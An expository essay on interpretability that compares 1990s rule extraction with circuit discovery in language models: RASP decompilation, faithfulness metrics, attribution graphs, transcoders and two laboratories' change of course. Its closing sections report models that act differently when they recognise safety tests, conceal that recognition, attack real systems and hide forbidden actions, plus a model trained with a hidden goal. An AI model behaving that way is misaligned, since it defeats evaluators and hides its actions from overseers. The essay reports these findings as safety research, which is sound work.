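In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), Huang, Bakalova and colleagues tried to recover a complete program from a trained transformer. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations resemble a transformer's. One operation scores pairs of positions in a sequence, another uses those scores to combine information from different positions, and a third processes each position separately.

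Their method first translates the whole transformer into an equivalent program. The translation is exact if the model still works when linear operations replace its layer normalisation, which rescales the activity between steps. The translation creates a separate variable for every path information can take through the model, so with four attention heads per layer, each extra layer multiplies the number of variables by ten and the number of lines by up to 100. A one-layer model becomes 56 lines, and a four-layer model becomes 16,201,616. By the same formula, a model with GPT-2 small's 12 layers and 12 heads per layer would need more than 10³² lines.

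The method therefore prunes the program in stages, without writing it out in full. It removes parts that have little effect on the output, then tries to replace the remaining learned operations with simple ones, such as "find the same symbol" or "look at the previous position". The 56-line and 16-million-line programs both came from models that had learned to find the most frequent symbol in a string, and both shrank to three lines. The short program counts the symbols and gives the highest score to the most common one. The length of a literal translation can therefore be a very poor estimate of the length of the shortest description.

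Huang and colleagues trained models with up to four layers, or roughly 3 million parameters, on strings of up to 50 symbols. They counted a decompilation as successful if the program matched the model at every relevant position on at least 90 per cent of inputs, including strings of up to 150 symbols.

| Tasks | Number | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, model worked on longer strings | 8 | 8 |
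| Algorithms, model failed on longer strings | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, model worked on longer strings | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages, model failed on longer strings | 3 | 0 |

The models were similar in size, so size does not explain why only some had short programs. The unsuccessful extractions failed first on fidelity, since no pruned program reached 90 per cent. Huang and colleagues argue that models which fail on longer strings probably rely on a collection of heuristics that has no short program. The email network is consistent with this, since it too had learned something more complicated than the intended rule.

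However, the failures are weaker evidence than the successes, because the method also failed on five languages where the model did work on longer strings, and because it can fail for technical reasons. For brackets nested up to three levels deep, for example, the model stopped working properly when linear operations replaced its layer normalisation.

Some successful programs also needed human interpretation. The program for brackets nested up to four levels deep has only four lines, but one line is a learned function with no simple replacement. The researchers examined its inputs and outputs and found that it allows a closing bracket when there are more opening brackets than closing ones, and allows the string to end when the numbers are equal.

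Unlike most circuits, these programs apply to strings of different lengths and do not depend on a particular template. Still, Huang and colleagues think a simple program is unlikely to describe a whole language model, because the model's training data are too varied. They find it plausible that language models contain short programs for individual tasks, but they have not yet tested their method on a language model.

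## Tests of circuits in language models

A circuit covers much less of a model's behaviour than a complete program would, but researchers have found and tested circuits in working language models. Their measurements resemble those used for rule extraction in the 1990s, with faithfulness in place of fidelity and the number of nodes or edges in place of the number of rules and conditions.

### Two early circuits

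The most studied circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examined how GPT-2 small picks the right name to end a sentence. In one example, Mary and John go to the store, and the sentence breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. According to the paper, some attention heads detect that "John" is repeated, others turn attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. The circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 heads. It uses 1.1 per cent of the possible pairs of a head and a position in the sentence.

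To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on similar sentences containing three unrelated names. They left the MLP blocks unchanged. In the full model, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average. With the circuit, this difference was 0.46 smaller, or 87 per cent of the full model's.

A high score did not guarantee that the circuit was complete. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that normally copy the name, the difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, then tested it by removing the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. The two still behaved alike when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large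 as the original difference. A simpler circuit without backup heads had matched the full model at least as well on the ordinary test, with a gap of only 0.1.

The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, a second mention of "Mary" should make it choose the wrong name more often. Adding a sentence about Mary raised the share of cases in which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent, while adding one about John did not raise it. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit.

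Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried similar methods on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small. They studied how the model produces the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, using six topics on which it did well. Of the model's 5,200 attention heads and MLP blocks, 45 supplied 80 per cent of the total direct contribution towards the correct letter. Copying the activity of those 45 parts from one question into another carried over most of the model's performance. These parts perform only the last steps of the computation, and the study did not examine how the model determines which answer is correct.

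Explaining what these parts represent was harder. Some heads seemed to look for "the nth item in a list", and Lieberum and colleagues could reduce the information those heads used for matching to three dimensions without hurting performance. But when random letters replaced A, B, C and D, the reduced version recovered only a third to a half of the performance, as measured by the model's loss. The study shows that researchers can locate important parts in a large model, but it cannot show whether size made those parts harder to explain, because the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Chinchilla scored close to chance when they had to answer with a letter.

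### How the test changes the score

The 87 per cent score for GPT-2 small depends on how researchers remove the rest of the model and how they average the results. Unlike fidelity, it is not a share of inputs. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the same circuit and changed only the test. They removed whole heads or single connections, replaced their activity with an average or with activity from another sentence, and did so at every position or only where the circuit did not need the part. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination of such choices.

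Some combinations scored above 100 per cent and others scored below 0. A score above 100 per cent means the circuit gives the right name a larger margin than the full model does, so the circuit must be missing parts that reduce this margin. The version that best matched the original claim removed connections at specific positions, and its median score was well above 100 per cent.

A circuit's score even depends on whether the results are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 / 2.25, or 89 per cent. Dividing for each sentence first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the second.

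Scores for individual sentences varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit therefore reproduced the model's average behaviour much better than its behaviour on particular sentences. Craven's fidelity scores reflected how many inputs a tree got wrong, though not which ones, because errors on different inputs could not cancel out.

Miller and colleagues traced part of the problem to an unclear definition of the correct circuit. They used a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries information that the model uses only to tell positions apart. Because positions are the same in every input, replacing the connection's activity with its activity on another input changes nothing, but setting it to zero removes the positional information. The connection therefore counts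 as part of the circuit only when the test sets activity to zero. Once the researchers defined the correct circuit using the same kind of replacement as the search methods, all three methods they tried found it perfectly. A faithfulness score can therefore be meaningful only if it is reported with what replaced the missing parts.

### Benchmarks for circuit methods

Benchmarks avoid some of this trouble by giving every method the same test. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compared methods on four tasks and five models. Attribution methods, such as attribution patching, and methods that learn which parts to switch off were among the best at locating the parts of a model that matter for a task. A second set of tests measured how well methods find the internal quantities that represent a given concept. The best method was one trained to find a concept that researchers had already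 specified. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's own neurons.

A public contest based on the benchmark, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), scored each method by the area under its curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so a method could not win just by returning a very large circuit. Combining several methods worked well, as did discarding parts whose effect on the model was unstable. The area score is useful for ranking methods, but it does not show how large a circuit must be before it can be trusted.

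The circuits that people interpret can be much less faithful than the largest ones tested. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes circuits built from sparse-autoencoder features, with extra nodes for whatever the autoencoders missed. The smaller circuits that the researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of 0.21, on a scale where 1 matches the full model. Removing the extra nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so even these circuits relied on activity that nobody had explained.

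### How much an attribution graph leaves unexplained

Attribution graphs have the same kind of gap, which their error nodes fill. The simplest way to measure it is to run the replacement model without error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues did this with their 18-layer model and found that it agreed with the original model 50 per cent of the time. They tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

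Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, report 98.7 per cent agreement for the smallest Qwen-3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. Their prompts asked the model to fill in the next field of a fixed format, so this figure cannot be compared fairly with the one for the 18-layer model. High agreement also did not guarantee a useful circuit, since removing the most important features they had found had no detectable effect for two of the three tasks they studied in this model.

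Two other scores measure how much influence passes through error nodes when they are present. The completeness score is the share of input to the important nodes that comes from features or tokens rather than errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt.

The replacement score is stricter than the completeness score because gaps accumulate along a path. If every node gets 80 per cent of its input from explained sources, the completeness score is 0.80, but only 64 per cent of the influence along a two-step path can be traced back to the prompt, and only 41 per cent along a four-step path. Ameisen and colleagues give scores for a prompt that ends "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone".

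| Type of transcoder | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two graphs are almost equally complete at each step, but the one from separate transcoders loses far more influence overall. Longer paths probably explain most of the difference. On the Copenhagen prompt described earlier, the average path had 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder.

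Scores on small open models are often higher. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a program for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Training one transcoder for the Llama model took 17 hours on eight H100 processors.

Average scores can hide complete failures on individual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitalisation, which the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal. The transcoder had probably been trained on little text of this kind. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations repeated the work on open models, and their joint report describes many cases where error nodes were too common to trace the important circuits.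 In their study of Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so their published examples are a selection of successes.

Measures of error do not always improve together. In the joint report, further training made a replacement for GPT-2 match the model's output probabilities more closely, reducing the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

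Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar conflict in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026). They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP block of Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, and trained one linear correction for the result. This matched the model's output probabilities better than transcoders did, although it reproduced the blocks' own outputs much less accurately. Some of what a transcoder learns may therefore have little effect on what the model writes. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons did worse on both measures, but they did not use the correction.

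### How large the graphs are

A transcoder typically has about a hundred active features at each token, so the full graph grows with the length of the prompt. Pruning usually cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500, but the pruned graph often still has tens of thousands of edges.

Ameisen and colleagues show the trade-off between a circuit's size and its completeness on a prompt that asks for the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group". The pruning threshold is roughly the share of influence on the output that pruning preserves, and everything removed counts as an error in the completeness score.

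| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Craven's promoter trees also grew much larger for the last few points of fidelity. But circuits and Craven's trees differ more in scope than in size. Each row in the table describes how a model chose one token on one prompt, while Craven's elevator tree covered every decision the controller could face.

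The diagrams in published case studies are smaller still. Researchers draw them by hand from part of a pruned graph, leaving out parts they consider necessary but uninteresting. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams explain, so the descriptions most readers see have no fidelity score.

### Whether interventions match the graph

An attribution graph predicts the effects of changing a feature. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and recorded how much each later feature changed. The rank correlation between predicted influence and measured change was 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. This is good evidence that the graphs identify which features influence each other. The comparison ignored signs, so it does not show whether the graphs correctly predicted increases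 and decreases.

A more general test made the same changes to activity in the original 18-layer model and the local replacement model, then compared the effects in later layers. One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (identical directions would score 1), and the squared error was about 40 per cent of the size of the response. The differences grew from layer to layer, so predictions were reasonably good a few layers ahead but much worse many layers ahead.

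Larger transcoders did not solve this problem. They reconstructed the model's activity more accurately, but their predicted responses were slightly worse in direction and could be far worse in size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the errors in size arise partly because the local replacement model does not recalculate the factors that rescale the residual stream.

Both tests also kept attention fixed, so they could not detect effects that come from changing where the model attends. In the case studies, the researchers usually tried interventions over several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. The Dallas experiment is still convincing because the model gave the specific answer that was predicted, but such results are clearer evidence that a mechanism exists than of how much of the behaviour it explains.

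### Different explanations that pass the same tests

Many different circuits could pass all the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this possibility in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using multi-layer perceptrons that had learned simple logical functions. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list and test every candidate explanation.

In tests, different circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have more than one interpretation. Several algorithms matched the network's internal activity under interventions, and one algorithm could match different parts of that activity.

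The six-unit example from the section on proofs, whose output is on when an odd number of units are on, shows how this can happen. Unit v1 alone is a working circuit there, but so are v2 and v4 together:

| x1 | x2 | v1 | v2 | v4 | Output from v1 alone | Output from v2 and v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | off | off | off | off | off |
| false | true | on | off | on | on | on |
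| true | false | off | on | on | off | off |
| true | true | on | on | off | on | on |

The first circuit reads x2 directly. The second compares the two inputs and then cancels out x1. Each matches the full network on every input, and removing any part of either would break the match. Since v3 duplicates v2 and v5 duplicates v4, there are five such circuits. Removing v1 or v2 from the full network changes some answers, so that test does not single out one circuit either.

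Nobody can repeat the full enumeration on a language model such as GPT-2 small, which has about 3 × 10²⁸ possible sets of 26 heads. The results for tiny networks prove that an explanation can pass the usual tests without being unique, but they do not show how many rival explanations a typical large model has. The rivals might also be so similar that choosing between them makes little practical difference.

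Transcoders add another source of variation, because their features depend partly on the training run. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders from different random starting points and looked for features that recurred. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 (roughly 30 per cent) had a close match in another run, but with 1 million features, only about 22,000 (roughly 2 per cent) did. The recurring features were more active than the rest and still accounted for 14 per cent of activity in the largest transcoder. Roughly half to three-quarters of the recurring features closely matched individual neurons. Two researchers could therefore build graphs of the same model from mostly different features, although the graphs might still support the same explanation after the features are grouped.

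Explanations can agree on every answer and still describe different mechanisms, as the 1995 survey's lenient criterion of consistency also allowed. The difference matters little for predicting a model's answers, but a great deal for changing the model or checking how it reached those answers.

### Training models to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers trained transformers in which most weights had to be zero, to make the models themselves easier to describe. Each part then has few connections, which leaves fewer paths to follow. To find circuits, the researchers removed as many parts as they could while keeping performance on a set of simple tasks.

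Gao and colleagues' circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary dense models with a comparable loss on the training text. They could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by including more edges. When they removed only the circuit's parts from the network, performance on the task dropped severely. Passing both tests makes it less likely that another part of the model could do the same job, which was the weakness of the first GPT-2 circuit.

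*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later examined single weights in weight-sparse transformers. A substantial share of the non-zero weights had an explanation that passed two kinds of check, a far larger share than in dense models, including Pythia-70m (about 70 million parameters).

Forcing most weights to zero restricts what a model of a given size can learn, and the 2026 study describes the sparse models as retaining "some language modeling capability". The 16-fold difference in circuit size is between models that predict text about equally well, so it does not reflect the extra size or training a sparse model needs to reach that level.

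Craven's objection to special training applies here too, since a readable sparse model does not explain the dense model that people already use. Gao and colleagues partly answer this by training a sparse model together with linear "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model, so that a model that combines layers from both still works. This ties the explanation to the original model more closely than the retraining methods of the 1990s did, although matching activations at each layer does not guarantee that the two models use the same mechanism within the layer.

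### What changes with model size

Few tests keep the task and the method the same while changing the size of the model. The one that comes closest is a study by Mao and colleagues of how language models handle a store of facts about a user. It covers three operations. "Write" extracts facts from a conversation, "manage" decides whether to add, update or delete an entry, and "read" answers a question from the store. Mao and colleagues gave the same prompts to four Qwen-3 models and traced 200 graphs for each operation in each model.

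They chose the features that recurred most often in these graphs and set them to zero on held-out examples. They then compared the resulting change in the probability of the model's answer with the change caused by removing random features from the same layers. The table gives the difference between the two, so a higher number means the chosen features mattered more.

| Parameters | Write, 10 features | Write, 100 features | Manage, 10 features | Read, 10 features |
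|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.004 | – | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| 4 billion | 0.697 | 0.721 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| 8 billion | 0.224 | 0.358 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| 14 billion | 0.351 | 0.410 | 0.048 | 0.146 |

In the 4-billion-parameter model, ten features affected writing almost as much as a hundred did, but in the 8-billion-parameter model, a hundred features had 60 per cent more effect than ten. Mao and colleagues conclude that larger models spread this computation over more features. If so, circuits in larger models need more nodes, much as Craven expected unit-by-unit extraction to produce more rules in larger networks.

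The evidence is suggestive but has several weaknesses. The effect on writing was larger at 14 billion parameters than at 8 billion, so there is no steady trend. Removing even a hundred features had less effect in the two largest models than removing ten did at 4 billion. Backup mechanisms like those in GPT-2 small could weaken the effect of removing features. All the transcoders had 163,840 features per layer, so those for the larger models may have captured less.

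Other comparisons across sizes have the same difficulty. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of 11.5 per cent with 88 active features per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model, the error was 21.7 per cent with 235 active features, even though its transcoder had three times as many features in total. This suggests that larger models are harder to imitate, but the two models and their transcoders also had different training data.

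Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Gemma 3 models from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters and found that the share of late-layer transcoder features that closely matched a single neuron rose from 5.9 to 37.1 per cent. They attribute a similar rise across all layers to the transcoders staying the same size while the models gained neurons. By contrast, the replacement and completeness scores in *CLT-Forge* were about the same for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, but both models are small.

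Wang and colleagues took only a first look at how the next larger model, GPT-2 medium, chooses between two names. As in the smaller model, few heads directly affected the answer, but some of them did not attend to either name, which suggested a more complicated mechanism.

None of these studies measured whether larger models need graphs with more nodes to reach the same completeness on the same prompts, or whether interventions match a graph's predictions less well as models grow. Either experiment would need transcoders of comparable quality for every model, because a poorer transcoder could also make a graph larger or less accurate.

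## What surveys, readers and laboratories reported

Researchers in rule extraction and circuit discovery rarely changed the size of a network while keeping everything else the same. The belief that rule extraction failed to scale therefore rests partly on what its researchers wrote about their own field, and many current judgements about circuits likewise rest partly on researchers' accounts of their own work. These researchers knew the methods well, but they were also promoting methods of their own and working to deadlines.

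### Who said that rule extraction did not scale

The most direct criticism came from Craven, who wrote in his 1996 thesis that earlier methods lacked generality, scalability or both. Some searched a set of rules that grew exponentially with the number of inputs, and others produced separate rules for every unit. He presented his own new method, TREPAN, as "scalable to large networks and problems with high-dimensional input spaces", so he had a reason to dwell on the weaknesses of the old ones.

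Thrun had been more pessimistic a year earlier, but he extracted his 10,000 rules from a tiny network, so he was not describing an effect of network size.

Andrews and colleagues, reviewing the field in 1995, were mainly concerned with why networks needed explanations and how to compare the methods that supplied them. In their 1998 review, *Truth will come to light*, Tickle, Andrews and colleagues wanted a consistent theory for what had until recently been "a disparate collection of empirical results". Golea, one of the four authors, had proved in 1996 that extracting rules is NP-hard in many cases.

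In 1999, Craven and Shavlik conceded that work on rule extraction had had too little impact. They blamed issues that researchers commonly overlooked, and expected a significant impact if research turned to those issues. They also thought that recent trends had made readable descriptions of complex models more important than ever.

*Quo Vadis?* (Diederich, Tickle and Geva, 2010) was more resigned in tone. It pointed to significant applications over two decades, but found that data-mining tools generally did not include rule extraction and that a commercial breakthrough might still be some time away. The obstacles it named were a lack of evaluation techniques and a lack of larger benchmark data sets, which is a separate problem from network size. None of the 1998, 1999 and 2010 reviews lists network size as an obstacle in its abstract, where authors usually put their main conclusions. In this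 record, the complaint about scale comes mostly from Craven, who directed it at particular methods.

### Fidelity against accuracy

Zhou attributed the trouble to how researchers scored their rules. He and two colleagues had published a method that produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy under one setting, and moderate fidelity and high accuracy under another. He could not determine which setting was better from the four criteria in the 1995 survey.

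The two scores conflict only where the network is wrong. If it is wrong on a share e of the inputs, then

fidelity + accuracy ≤ 2 − e,

because each of those inputs can count towards only one of the two scores.

This limit is too loose to explain Craven's results. His telephone-fault ensembles were wrong in 34.7 per cent of cases, so the two scores could add up to at most 165.3 per cent, but TREPAN's added up to 152.6 per cent. For heart disease, the limit was 184.5 per cent and TREPAN reached 179.2 per cent. Something else, such as the trees' size or the artificial inputs, kept the scores below the limit.

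The limit also loosens as networks become more accurate. If a network is wrong on only 1 per cent of inputs, rules that copy it perfectly lose one percentage point of accuracy. Zhou's dilemma is therefore a good criticism of how the field evaluated extracted rules, but it cannot explain a collapse of fidelity in larger and more accurate networks. Zhou suspected that the dilemma was affected by the complexity of the network, the complexity of the task and the amount of training data, but he left this question to future work.

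Zhou's remedy was to drop one of the two criteria, depending on the researcher's goal. Some researchers had advertised 100 per cent fidelity, which doesn't help someone who only wants good predictions. Zhou also cites six studies in which the extracted rules generalised better than the network. Those rules are useful to someone who wants a readable classifier, but their better performance shows that they differ from the network. Circuits that score above 100 per cent on faithfulness have the same problem, since they outperform the model they are supposed to explain.

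### Other explanations for the decline

Zhou's argument suggests a commercial reason why few people used rule extraction, which is that many users didn't need a neural network in the first place. Extraction is worth the trouble only when a network predicts better than a model people can already read. Otherwise, as Zhou notes, they should use the readable model. Craven had to pick tasks on which networks beat decision trees, and even then, the trees extracted for the promoter task were not significantly more accurate than the much shorter ones C4.5 produced.

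The wider field was also losing interest in neural networks. In the late 1990s and the 2000s, many machine-learning researchers moved to support vector machines and ensembles of decision trees. Some specialists in rule extraction moved too, and applied their methods to another kind of opaque model. Diederich edited a book on extracting rules from support vector machines in 2008, and *Quo Vadis?* cites three papers on the subject from 2005. If researchers had stopped extracting rules from networks because the networks had grown too large to describe, one would expect to find complaints about large networks instead. The timing fits a fall in demand for networks, but it doesn't establish the cause.

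Another difficulty was finding networks to explain. Craven trained the networks for six of his eight problems himself and relied on personal favours for the other two. His acknowledgements thank Weigend for suggesting the exchange-rate network and supplying both the network and its data, and Crites for answering "a deluge of e-mail" about the elevator controller. Researchers who train the networks they explain can choose tasks that suit their method, and usually nobody else is waiting for the explanation.

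Rule extraction may have declined because vendors left it out of data-mining tools and users never tried it, or vendors may have left it out because users did not want it. Circuit discovery has better access to shared models and software, so a shortage of either would not explain a future loss of interest in it. Anyone can download the same open language models, and in May 2025 Anthropic released software that produces attribution graphs for popular ones, along with a website for exploring the graphs (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025).

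I put most weight on the lack of an advantage over readable models and on the general move away from networks, because both can explain why rule extraction declined while networks were still small. But the methods may also have been partly to blame, since MofN's rules for NETtalk averaged nearly 38 conditions each, and rules that long gave users a good reason to give up on them.

### Whether people understand short descriptions

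Craven defined comprehensibility as how easily we can inspect and understand a model, but he measured the number of tests and conditions. Other researchers of the 1990s did much the same. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues tested actual readers in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (2011).

The researchers presented classification models as decision tables, binary decision trees, ordinary if-then rules, and "oblique" rules, whose conditions compare weighted sums with a threshold. Participants answered questions about the models, and the researchers recorded their accuracy, speed and confidence. Decision tables, which set out combinations of conditions in a grid with the answer for each, did best on all three measures, and participants found them the easiest to use. Larger models led to more mistakes and slower answers.

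Size and layout therefore both matter to readers, but a count of conditions doesn't measure layout. Baesens and colleagues had already taken layout into account in a 2003 study that combined rule extraction with decision tables to evaluate credit risk. *Quo Vadis?* cites this study as one of its applications of rule extraction.

The experiment tested whether people could work out what a model would answer, which is a modest kind of understanding. Someone can follow Diederich's rule about eleven word stems to the right answer without knowing why those stems matter.

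Freitas (2014), in *Comprehensible Classification Models*, made a related objection to size as a measure of comprehensibility, because it ignores what a model means. A doctor may find a short rule baffling if it contradicts what she knows about a disease, but readily accept a longer one if every condition in it makes medical sense. Users may also distrust a very short model because it seems too simple for the problem.

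These objections weaken the evidence for the field's successes more than the evidence for its failures. A list of 10,000 rules is unreadable whatever the rules mean, so great length is good evidence that a description has failed. A tree with four tests, like the one for the elevator controller, might be easy to understand, but its short length alone doesn't show that it is.

### How long it takes to read a graph

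Attribution graphs depend even more on their readers, who have to label the features, group them and decide what the graph means. In 2025 Anthropic reported that reading a graph took a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words, and that its researchers got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If each graph takes three hours and failures take as long as successes, one satisfying explanation takes about twelve hours of skilled work.

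The researchers warned that the share was hard to quantify. They had built the method, chosen the prompts and judged what counted as "satisfying", so the figure is not comparable with a fidelity score. It may be too high, since they knew what to look for, or too low, since they may have picked difficult prompts. It also describes their experience at one moment, so it cannot show whether the success rate falls as models grow.

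Reading time is a more serious problem for scale. Language models now process texts of thousands of words, and each token adds about a hundred active features to the full graph. A person who needs hours to read the graph for one short prompt cannot read the graphs for a long task, even if every graph is accurate.

This has led several researchers to automate the reading. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a program that measures how each feature responds to prompts that vary one concept at a time, then groups features that respond similarly. On two well-known circuits about capital cities, the resulting graphs averaged 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement, so nearly half of the influence on the output remained untraced. Capitals are an easy test, because researchers already know roughly what the groups should be. Neither score measures whether the program's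 labels would help a reader predict what the model does next.

### Why two laboratories changed course

The case for explaining models completely starts from how little anyone knows about how they work. Amodei (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chooses some words over others. But by the end of 2026, interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had stopped treating a complete explanation as their main goal.

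DeepMind's team announced its change first. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, wrote that they were disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, their own included, and that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt "far out of reach". They gave several reasons:

- Models spread concepts over many neurons, and even over several layers.
- Sparse autoencoders and similar methods leave a large approximation error that "shows no signs of going away".
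- When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts compensate, which muddies the results.
- Models now write long chains of reasoning, use tools and take many turns, all of which makes the computation much more complicated.

Craven would have known the first two as distributed representations and imperfect fidelity. The last is mostly new, because his networks gave each answer in a single pass, whereas an agent's answer may depend on thousands of tokens that the model wrote before reaching it.

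Nanda and colleagues also thought the field had been measuring the wrong thing. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activity from a few active features. But they found it hard to say what a given reconstruction error meant for understanding the model, and they learned more from trying the features on practical tasks. They had expected a classifier built on a few readable features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, and it mostly did not. Diederich, Tickle and Geva had made a similar complaint about poor evaluation fifteen years earlier, though Nanda and colleagues had far better data.

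Nanda and colleagues prefer "proxy tasks", which give objective feedback on progress towards a larger goal. In one, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who did not know the goal tried to discover it. Like the experiment by Huysmans and colleagues, this task tests what readers can find out, but its question is much closer to what users of an explanation need to know.

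Their main example of a pragmatic success comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising safety tests, and appeared to have stopped misbehaving in them altogether. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a direction of internal activity associated with that recognition. When they subtracted this direction, the model misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases. They did not need a circuit to do this, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple direction.

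A year later, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had historically aimed to understand networks' mechanisms fully, and now favoured work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. His reasons mostly concern present-day safety work. Newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people can catch less by reading their output. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic wants to know why.

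*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced one tool that suits these aims, the natural language autoencoder. One copy of a language model turns internal activity into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. The two are trained together to make the rebuilding accurate. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

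Such a description takes seconds to read, while a graph takes hours. But it shows only what the activity contains, not how the model computed it or what the model will do with it. Training also doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to check their findings with other methods.

These changes are some evidence that the ambitious goal is difficult, because both teams had worked on it for years and had better access to large models than almost anyone else. But a team can drop a goal because it is impossible, because progress is slow, or because other work has become urgent. Nanda and colleagues complain of slow progress, while Lindsey writes mainly about urgent safety work. Nanda and colleagues also say they do not rule out success with more time, and call ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several". Neither team reports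 the pattern expected from a failure to scale, which is success on small models followed by failure on large ones.

The circumstances also differ from those of the 1990s, when rule extraction struggled to find users. The interpretability teams have users inside their own companies, who need answers sooner than the teams could produce a complete explanation.

### Those who still want a complete explanation

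*Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people still work full time on the ambitious programme. It also lists eight published critiques, including *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* and the DeepMind team's own post.

Cammarata, the most optimistic of the defenders, argues that researchers misjudged how readable neurons are. He recalls that in 2023 raters gave the median neuron in a small language model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. His preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, suggest that roughly 90 per cent of neurons have one main function when he counts positive and negative activity separately. About 7 per cent more have two related functions, and he does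 not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

Cammarata also trained versions of an image-recognition network across a 300-fold range of sizes, and found them broadly legible at every size. This is close to the experiment that Craven never ran, and the result contradicts the idea that larger networks must have less readable parts. However, Cammarata judged legibility himself, and he warns that his percentages shift with the threshold for calling something "one thing".

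Even if he is right, a network with readable parts can have a description too long to read. In his small image networks, a single neuron covers many kinds of car, while in the large ones, separate neurons cover specific kinds. Each neuron's description stays clear, but the number of descriptions grows. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons in its MLP blocks. Reading one line about each, at ten seconds a line, would take more than 4,500 hours, and the reader would still not know how the neurons connect.

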